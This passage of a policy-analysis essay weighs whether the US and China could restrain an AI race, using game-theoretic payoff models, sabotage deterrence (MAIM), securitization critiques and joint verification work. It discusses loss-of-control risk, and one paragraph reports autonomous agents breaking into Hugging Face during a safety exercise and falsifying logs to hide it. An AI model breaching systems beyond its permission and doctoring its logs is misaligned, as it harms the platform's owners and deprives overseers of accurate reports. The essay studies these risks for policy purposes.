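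The larger bargain would require China to trust the promises of a state it could no longer resist. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*: a state that expects to grow stronger cannot easily bind itself not to use its strength later. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, as Aschenbrenner believes, China would have less reason to rely on his offer, because it could not enforce the terms. The history of the Quebec Agreement also gives reason for doubt. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, even though Britain was a close ally and the partner in that agreement.

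The timing of the offer makes this worse. Aschenbrenner wants to make it partly to head off "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects, and in a footnote he foresees the incentive to strike first that Futerman later raised against him. But if the United States waits to make the offer until it is clearly winning, that incentive will be near its peak. And if Anthropic is right that the competition has no finish line, China may never reach a point where it knows it has lost.

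The leader could make its promises easier to believe by making the offer earlier, while China still had the means to retaliate, and by admitting foreign inspectors to its own laboratories. It could also hand over benefits that it could not take back, such as medical discoveries. Each step would reduce the freedom that the lead was meant to secure. The leader's language also affects how believable its promises are. In an earlier essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei hoped that AI superiority might lead to an "eternal 1991," a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Chinese Communist leaders have spent decades trying to avoid the same fate.

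### The view from Beijing

China's leaders have their own reason to want strength before agreement. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says he is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in every layer of the technology. Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was open to selling, to develop its own industry.

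Primacy advocates think China would compete whatever Washington did. Some evidence supports them. Anthropic notes that China's main industrial programs for chips began years before the American export controls. But a government that feared losing access to foreign technology would also start such programs, and the controls have since confirmed that fear.

Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." A newspaper editorial is not a negotiating position, but the Chinese government has made the same complaint. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

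If both countries stopped training more capable systems on the same day, the United States would keep the better models and everything it could do with them, giving up only the chance to get further ahead. China would give up its chance to catch up. Chinese officials can find the aim of keeping a lead stated openly. Amodei urged democracies to keep theirs "as large as possible" in the same essay that proposed a global arrangement, and in Anthropic's preferred future China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

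China has faced this choice before. In 1963 it denounced the treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests as a fraud meant to preserve their monopoly. It tested its own bomb the following year. In 1988 Deng Xiaoping said that China would not have had its standing as an influential great power without its bombs and satellites. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, long after it had built its own weapons, and as one of the five states that the treaty allows to have them.

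Aschenbrenner calls the nonproliferation bargain the only path shown to work, and many countries did give up the nuclear option in return for civilian technology. But several of the most capable ones, such as Japan and West Germany, were already under American protection. China has no such protector, and his offer would give it a position like Japan's in the nuclear order, even though China's own experience taught it to hold out for one like the Soviet Union's.

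Each government would therefore prefer to negotiate after improving its position, but they cannot both be ahead. Delaying a limit until China had closed part of the gap would answer much of the Chinese objection, but it would also shrink the lead that, on the American argument, makes an agreement safe to sign.

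## The view that self-interest can lead rivals to restraint

A government can want to stop an AI race without caring about humanity if it expects the race to end badly for its own country. The United States and China would each only need to conclude that they would be safer if nobody built superintelligence than if both raced to build it.

Gideon Futerman turned to this argument after readers complained that his essay *Against Aschenbrenner* had left out incentives. Five months after that essay, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted the main assumptions of the case for racing and argued that they lead to the opposite conclusion.

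### What could go wrong for the winner

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage large enough to defeat a nuclear power. They also assume that states know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They do not defend either claim. There is little reason to race without these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts them should expect great-power war, loss of control or a dangerous concentration of power at home.

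Futerman had already argued against Aschenbrenner that war was a danger because a rival would have reason to strike before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman add that the rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories, hoping the response would stay limited.

The United States could avoid a Chinese attack in three ways, and none fits well with the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence would do, in which case there would be no rival to beat. Washington might keep the project secret, but that would be hard because the project needs so much power, construction and staff. Or China might expect to win and see no need to attack, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the comfortable lead he wanted to use for caution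 would also give China the most reason to strike. Espionage doesn't solve this, because China would erase the American lead if it could steal the models and would find an attack more attractive if it couldn't.

Loss of control also becomes more likely. Rivals could match or interrupt a slow improvement, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, which leaves researchers the least time to learn how to control the result. Katzke and Futerman claim only that the assumption behind racing makes loss of control more likely and worse, and they take no position on how likely it is in general.

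Even if a state kept control of its AI system, power would be concentrated in the few people who ran it. They would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could stage a coup. Winning the race might therefore end the democracy that America had raced to protect. This is the weakest of the three reasons for restraint, because a leader who expects to be in charge may not see it as a drawback.

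Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also name three dangers, but theirs are war, loss of control, and the chance that a state that starts a race will be overtaken. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack to prevent defeat. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and one nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war with another over what looks like harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

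People who hold this view worry more about miscalculation. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A race could also encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions, as the Soviet "dead hand" system shows is possible. And a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting.

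### Why a shared danger may not be enough

Sears, like Lewis-Jones, thought a state that ignores a threat to all of humanity fails by its own standard. Katzke and Futerman agree that no nation would survive the end of humanity, but show that a state may still have reason to run the risk. Suppose American officials think building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If they regard those outcomes as equally bad, they will build it, because 10 percent is less than 20.

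In the same example, the officials would do better to wait if they became convinced that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent. Their choice depends on what they expect China to do, and Chinese officials could be reasoning the same way about them.

Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has two main models for this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back, and prefers to race otherwise. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A treaty in a prisoner's dilemma has to overcome a constant temptation to cheat, while a treaty in a stag hunt mainly has to assure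 each side that the other will hold back.

Most models of an AI race build on *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams compete to build AI first and can gain speed by neglecting safety. Hostility between the teams makes a disaster more likely. Knowing too much about a rival's progress can too, because a team that sees it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. So two rival governments may each need to know whether the other is keeping a promise, but could be safer not knowing exactly how far the other has got.

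In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one at a time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at all cognitive tasks.) Each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, which leaves the dilemma intact. Then they lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a leader might not achieve domination if rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centers. Racing alone now has the same value as mutual restraint, but racing is still better if the rival races, so a nervous government would race anyway. Their case therefore relies heavily on the further claim that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

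### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 60 to each side, winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −100. A state that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability *q* and otherwise wins. If both race, haste raises the probability to *q* + 0.1, and if they avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. The average payoffs are then:

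- racing alone: 100(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 100 − 200*q*
- holding back while the rival races: 0(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = −100*q*
- both racing: 50(0.9 − *q*) − 100(*q* + 0.1) = 35 − 150*q*

| One state's payoff | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 80 | 40 | −60 |
| Both race | 20 | −10 | −85 |
| It holds back while the rival races | −10 | −30 | −80 |

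At *q* = 0.1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets more from racing than from restraint whether its rival holds back (80 rather than 60) or races (20 rather than −10). At *q* = 0.3 it is a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, a state gets 60 from restraint and 40 from racing, but if the rival races, it gets −30 from restraint and −10 from racing. At *q* = 0.8 restraint is better whatever the rival does.

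The game changes at two values of *q*. Racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint when 100 − 200*q* = 60, which gives *q* = 0.2. Racing and holding back are equally good replies to a racing rival when 35 − 150*q* = −100*q*, which gives *q* = 0.7.

The gap between 0.2 and 0.7 is wide because holding back does little good once the rival is racing. It lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 0.1, and the state that holds back would still suffer any catastrophe that occurred. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *I* is the cost of the attack and *D* is the damage from retaliation. With an even chance of success, the prize must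 be worth more than the damage from retaliation plus twice the cost of the attack. More destructive weapons therefore make each side more cautious, and a side that waits survives. In an AI race, the loser has no second strike to deter the winner, and waiting does not protect it from the winner's mistakes.

The value states place on peace also affects how much risk it takes to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar model in which mutual restraint is worth 0. The change comes at a 50 percent risk if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, at 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. In the example above, catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, but the change comes at 20 percent because both states are fairly content with the status quo.

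A freeze might keep China in second place and so be worth only 20 to Beijing, which would double the Chinese threshold to 0.4. At *q* = 0.3, the United States would hold back if China did, but China would race, so the United States would too. A limit that let China close part of the gap would be worth more to Beijing and could restore the stag hunt.

### When losing looks as bad as catastrophe

Now suppose that each government regards defeat as the end of the nation, so that losing is worth −100, the same as catastrophe. The values of racing alone and mutual restraint do not change. Holding back while the rival races is now worth −100 at any level of risk, and a mutual race is worth −10 − 100*q*.

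| One state's payoff when losing is worth −100 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 80 | 40 | −60 |
| Both race | −20 | −40 | −90 |
| It holds back while the rival races | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Racing is now the best reply to racing at every value of *q* below 0.9, the point at which two racers are certain to cause a catastrophe. Even at *q* = 0.8, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because it prefers a small chance of winning to none. During the Cold War, some Americans expressed this attitude as "Better dead than Red." Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the slogan and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

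National securitization makes losing seem worse, so a state must be surer of its rival before it holds back. Restraint is still possible because the threshold stays at 0.2. Above it, a state that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to do the same, however terrible losing would be. At *q* = 0.3, a state that values losing at 0 should hold back if it believes there is at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will too. If it values losing at −100, it needs at least a 75 percent chance. At *q* = 0.8, the same change raises the required chance from zero to about 8 percent.

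Ambition undermines restraint in a different way. If a government came to prize supremacy for its own sake and valued winning at 150, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. A risk of 0.3 would again produce a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance about the rival would help. In this example, a government that arms because it fears domination is easier to bargain with than one that wants to dominate, even if their public statements are the same.

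Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect, because a state needs less confidence in its rival's compliance as the advantage of mutual restraint over a mutual race grows. They are right about that relationship, but they also treat being at an adversary's mercy as being as bad as extinction. Under that assumption, which the second table uses, a state may need a good deal of confidence. A promise alone would not provide it, since no penalty for breaking one matches the stakes. Much therefore depends on whether each side could observe what the other is building.

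### The moratorium model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interests. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, but the paper includes the formulas, so anyone can check how the result depends on the assumptions.

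Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing. A pause brings complete safety. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that they base on surveys of AI researchers. Everything else depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between the two states
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes all)
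- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against a safe victory worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which is low when a small lead almost guarantees victory

Let *p* be the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy, and let *B* = 0.15/*σ* stand for the boost that a state gets from racing. A state prefers to join a rival's pause when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*p* − 1

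and prefers to pause even while the rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*p* − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with *σ* = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9, each pauses even without assurance that the other will. Someone who thinks human extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good should therefore favor a mutual pause, though many would still race if they expected the rival to.

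The thresholds fall when winning matters less. If *W* is 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall when the technology is more uncertain, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 gives thresholds of about 0.8 and 2.2. Progress that convinces both governments that superintelligence is within reach therefore makes racing more tempting.

An uneven race can produce an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway, so it can pause with little risk of losing, but the laggard sees cutting corners while the leader waits as its only chance. A large American lead might thus make Washington more willing to stop and Beijing less willing. Primacy advocates instead expect a rival to accept limits once it sees that it cannot catch up.

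When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still wins, and does so safely. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, which would leave both states without the prize. The model also fixes the racer's risk at 15 percent however hard the states compete, which probably makes a mutual race look better than it would be.

Two RAND studies reach similar but less optimistic conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, so each chooses only how fast to go. When the perceived benefits of coming first exceed the perceived risks of haste, both countries accelerate. When the risks look greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds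 that adding a cumulative risk of catastrophe to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that cannot be sure of its rival could instead threaten to sabotage the rival's project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that sought AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to disable its project before it was finished.

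A rival might begin with spying and covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or attack other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such threats are realistic because the largest data centers are too big and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. They suggest drawing a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help.

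MAIM in its minimal form needs no treaty and so no AI authority, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it would lead to one. States that could already damage each other's projects might agree to inspections to avoid attacks based on bad intelligence, which would bring them to the fourth level, inspected limits. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations.

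In the worked example, at *q* = 0.1, racing alone is worth 80 and mutual restraint 60. If successful sabotage left the racing state with 0, it would need to succeed only a little more than a quarter of the time to make racing worse than restraint. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it destroyed, because the state loses the project either way. In that case a state whose project is destroyed still gets 60, so it loses nothing by trying. If the attack also did enough damage to leave the state with 50, sabotage would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to make racing worse than restraint.

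Critics doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. The attacker would probably have to threaten wider punishment to deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake, and that would carry a much greater risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and distributed computing will gradually reduce the need for large data centers, so sabotage could at most delay dangerous systems.

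Red lines are also hard to draw. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI takes over research gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think coding agents may already be an early stage of this. A state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI also considers the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It recommends drawing the line much earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily.

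The attacker may also be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that in 2018 the United States raised the possibility of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept some risk of American domination than to risk nuclear retaliation. Governments also regard training AI as normal and bombing a data center as an outrage, and this kind of deterrence would require them to change both views.

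Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints apply to any race for superintelligence. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM, and agreed signals would at least reduce the confusion. They say that critics rely too much on the nuclear comparison, because MAIM works by preventing a project's completion and so needs neither a force that survives a first strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. Red lines can stay somewhat vague, as they do in cyber deterrence, where no rival has tested how large an attack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. They also expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to react, whereas MIRI thinks it could happen too quickly for that.

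The reply about the nuclear comparison is fair, but the proponents' own comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The two states that matter most for AI both have them, and each would be threatening facilities on the other's territory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be. Such threats may be a useful way to gain a few years for negotiation, provided that both sides understand them in the same way.

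### Leaders who doubt the danger

Self-interest leads a government to restraint only if it believes in the danger. In the RAND model, both countries have the same perceptions. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as an objective fact and leave different beliefs to future work. In the original worked example, where losing is worth 0, suppose one government puts the risk, *q*, at 0.1 and the other puts it at 0.3. The less worried government will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that its rival will race, so it races too. If the more worried government put the risk at 0.8, it would hold back even though its rival was racing.

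In the same way, two worried governments will both race if each puts the risk at 0.3 but thinks the other puts it at 0.1, even though an honest conversation would have shown them that neither needed to.

Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to race for it, so the greater danger comes from leaders who believe in the rewards of winning but not in the risks. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find little concern in his administration about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The models cannot show how far leaders in either country hold such beliefs, which requires separate evidence.

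Katzke and Futerman have a partial answer, because only one of their three dangers depends on a technical judgment about control. A president who is certain that American engineers can control superintelligence still has to consider what China would do while they built it. If *q* includes the risk of war, it rises with the rival's fear of losing. National securitization in Beijing would then make racing more dangerous for Washington and could push the game past the threshold of 0.2, even as it made Beijing harder to reassure. But this danger would lead to restraint only if the president took China's fear seriously.

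Shared evidence might bring the two estimates closer together, which gives the second level of AI authority, a joint assessment, more strategic value than its low cost suggests. Each side would still have reason to be suspicious, because a country that is behind may exaggerate the danger to slow the leader, and the leader may do the same to keep others back. Findings that go against the interests of the country presenting them would be the most persuasive.

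Governments can also reduce the danger without agreeing on its size. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

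The worked example suggests that shared research could also encourage a race. If it cut *q* from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race would fall from 40 to 20 percent, making two states that were about to race much safer. But the stag hunt would also turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, so two states that had been holding back out of fear might start racing.

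## The view that security framing is itself the obstacle

Sears, the advocates of primacy and the theorists of self-interest all treat AI as a matter of survival, though they differ over whose survival is at stake. Some scholars think this framing does harm no matter whose survival a government has in mind, because emergencies concentrate power and cut debate short, and rivals have good reason to distrust a state that claims to act for everyone. Their alternative is to handle AI through ordinary regulation and have rivals work together on narrow technical problems.

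### Who speaks for humanity

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry argue against Sears in *Existential Security: Safeguarding Humanity or Globalising Power?* (2023), written for the memorial forum on his work. They credit him with bringing an explicit theory of security to the study of existential risk. But they argue that a scholar who calls for humanity's protection is making a securitizing move as well as describing a danger, and that someone then has to decide who counts as humanity and what protecting it requires.

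In the past, people who spoke for humanity or civilization often excluded others by classing them as savages. Treating everyone as one endangered population can also hide that some countries create much more of the danger than others. With AI, the two countries that build the leading systems might ask the rest of the world to accept emergency measures against a danger those two countries created.

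Hobson and Corry draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply. Without a world government, that decision would fall to states and experts who are already powerful. They fear that a "global security elite" would pass off the interests of dominant states as those of humanity. Sears thought the great powers together would decide whether the world acts on a warning, which is close to what Hobson and Corry fear.

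They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and close, like a missile on its launcher, while a risk is a condition that could lead to harm later. Emergency powers can end when a threat passes, but a risk may last indefinitely. Their extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis," which they read as leading to global surveillance. An authority that had to stop anyone in the world from training a dangerous AI system could face the same problem, because it would never know when it could safely end its monitoring.

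Hobson and Corry mostly raise questions, and they do not show that a campaign against an existential risk has ever had these effects. National securitization also concentrates power, and it leaves each government to judge its own claims of emergency. The objection is strongest against the fifth level of AI authority, where one body would decide who may build the technology, and has little force against an incident channel, which gives nobody power over anyone else.

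The objection does help explain why Beijing distrusts American appeals to the common good. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger "the US and the world," according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei thought the world's safety required China to stay behind.

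### The catastrophic narrative in policy

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI Going Rogue?*, doubt the warning about existential risk from AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, found through a database search in September 2024. Many included calculations of when AI might escape human control or how likely this was. Almost none covered the chips, investment and politics on which any such future would depend.

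They argue that these calculations make speculation look precise and imply that someone must act immediately. By that standard, the 15 percent chance of catastrophe in the moratorium model is suspect, though a skeptic can use a lower number in the formulas.

Bareis and colleagues think the narrative already affects policy. Besides von der Leyen's speech, they cite the choice of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of extinction, to chair a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." Politicians have limited attention, and in this view, focusing on a hypothetical takeover leaves them less time for the power of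 large technology companies or police use of AI against vulnerable groups. Talk of all-powerful AI also raises the companies' value.

The evidence for this influence is weak. A review of academic papers cannot show what legislators responded to, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Bareis and colleagues also write that Vice President Vance's ties to technology investors helped move existential risk to the center of American policymaking. That claim is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris, in which he named foreign adversaries as the danger.

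Part of Bareis and colleagues' argument is also out of date. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Although this was very far from extinction, AI acting outside its operators' control had become a present harm, the kind they want regulators to deal with first.

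### Regulating AI as a risk

Corry proposed an alternative in 2012, in work on climate change. He distinguished security politics aimed at threats from a "second-order" kind that manages the conditions that could lead to harm. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells apply a later version of this distinction to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
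|---|---|---|---|
| What officials describe | Direct harm to something that must survive | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem open to compromise |
| What they aim for | Defense | Better management and resilience | The best balance of costs and benefits |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goals |

One government can use more than one of these approaches. The researchers counted 696 references to China in a 2019 report by a US national security commission on AI. About 11 percent of the passages they coded in that report concerned militarization and 3 percent concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 2 percent concerned militarization and 20 percent concerned regulation.

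Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Makers of drugs and aircraft have long accepted similar duties, so a government can impose such a rule without declaring an emergency. It can also drop the rule easily, as Trump did when he revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Risk regulation suits rivals because it doesn't require them to identify an enemy. American and Chinese officials, for example, can discuss how to test a model without accusing each other of anything. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells admit that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent, and they hope AI will eventually move into ordinary politics.

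Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not reject national securitization entirely. A government that fears AI-designed biological weapons may force its companies to adopt safeguards that protect other countries too. Security rules meant to stop China from copying American models could also keep those models from terrorists. They conclude that how officials describe the threat and which measures they choose matter more than whether they present the nation or humanity as the thing to be protected. If they are right, Sears put too much weight on this last choice, the "referent object".

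### Where rivals could work together

Critics of security language need to identify a form of cooperation that rivals would accept without first agreeing that humanity is in danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for research that the United States and China could share at acceptable risk. It considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm.

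| Area | What rivals might develop together | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to confirm claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data center's chips and security; a partner could plant a backdoor and fake compliance |
| Protocols | Safety standards, or a common definition of an AI incident | Governments could bend the standards to their own interests |
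| Infrastructure | Testing software or a joint computing cluster | A partner could tamper with it or use it to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Test methods could help a rival improve its models; tests of hacking ability could expose national weaknesses |

Bucknall and colleagues found verification and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation. Verification mostly confirms a claim a developer has already made, whereas an evaluation can uncover something new. Confirming that a company trained a model on a particular dataset, for example, reveals less than finding out what data it used. Governments can also restrict what a check reveals. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Each side is also more likely to trust a tool it helped to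 build. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

Protocols are safer still, because they record what all the parties already know and give no one access to another country's systems. Evaluations are riskier, because testers often look for ways to draw out a model's full ability, and what they find can improve the model. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

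Bucknall and colleagues ranked kinds of cooperation by risk and did not study how much good each would do. Protocols score well partly because they require governments to give up so little, and for the same reason they may not restrain anyone. Verification research is more promising because governments would need its results for inspected limits, the fourth level of AI authority. But building an inspection tool with a rival does not oblige either government to let inspectors in.

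### Does working together lead to restraint?

The hope is that officials and scientists who solve small problems together will come to trust each other with larger ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly rely on this. They raise the value of not racing in their game from 3 to 5 because they expect deterrence and cooperation to reduce the dangers, and think cooperation might also make war less likely. The higher number is therefore not evidence that these benefits would follow.

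The Cold War offers some support. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each side measured a test on the other's territory in the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. But both governments had already signed the limit, so the experiment only had to remove a practical obstacle, which is a smaller achievement than persuading them to want a limit.

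Cooperation on subjects other than security seems to do less to ease rivalry. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, draws on the political scientist Tom Casier's study of relations between the European Union and Russia, where trade, energy and educational exchanges continued while security relations collapsed. Casier uses a theory from social psychology to explain that people who deal with each other directly think about particular contracts and problems, whereas leaders see a distant rival through general ideas about its character. Good working relationships rarely change those ideas. Max expects technical cooperation on AI to coexist with rivalry in the same way, perhaps indefinitely.

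Buying gas is unlike working on the weapons in dispute, so the comparison is not decisive. But AI research shows a similar pattern. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 Americans working on AI safety have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country. During those years, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and neither government agreed to slow down.

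Game theory suggests that trust could matter if the rivals are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Joint work on verification could then give each side the confidence it needs to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it trusted its rival completely, because racing leaves it better off whatever the rival does.

The two governments' conduct in 2026 looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. In November Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But when Trump agreed to the incident alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official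 quoted by VOA, thinks that summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Narrow cooperation can still build domestic institutions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Each country would gain a regulator that knew more about its laboratories, even if the governments never used the channel. That knowledge might later make limits easier to design, but it would not make either government want them.

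Technical language doesn't keep power out of the talks either. In May 2026 Bessent described a planned US-China protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that he said the United States would put in "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world." He also doubted there would be talks if China were ahead. Hobson and Corry's worry about dominant states therefore applies to routine technical standards too, though a country can refuse a standard more easily than an emergency measure.

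### Do limits need a survival claim?

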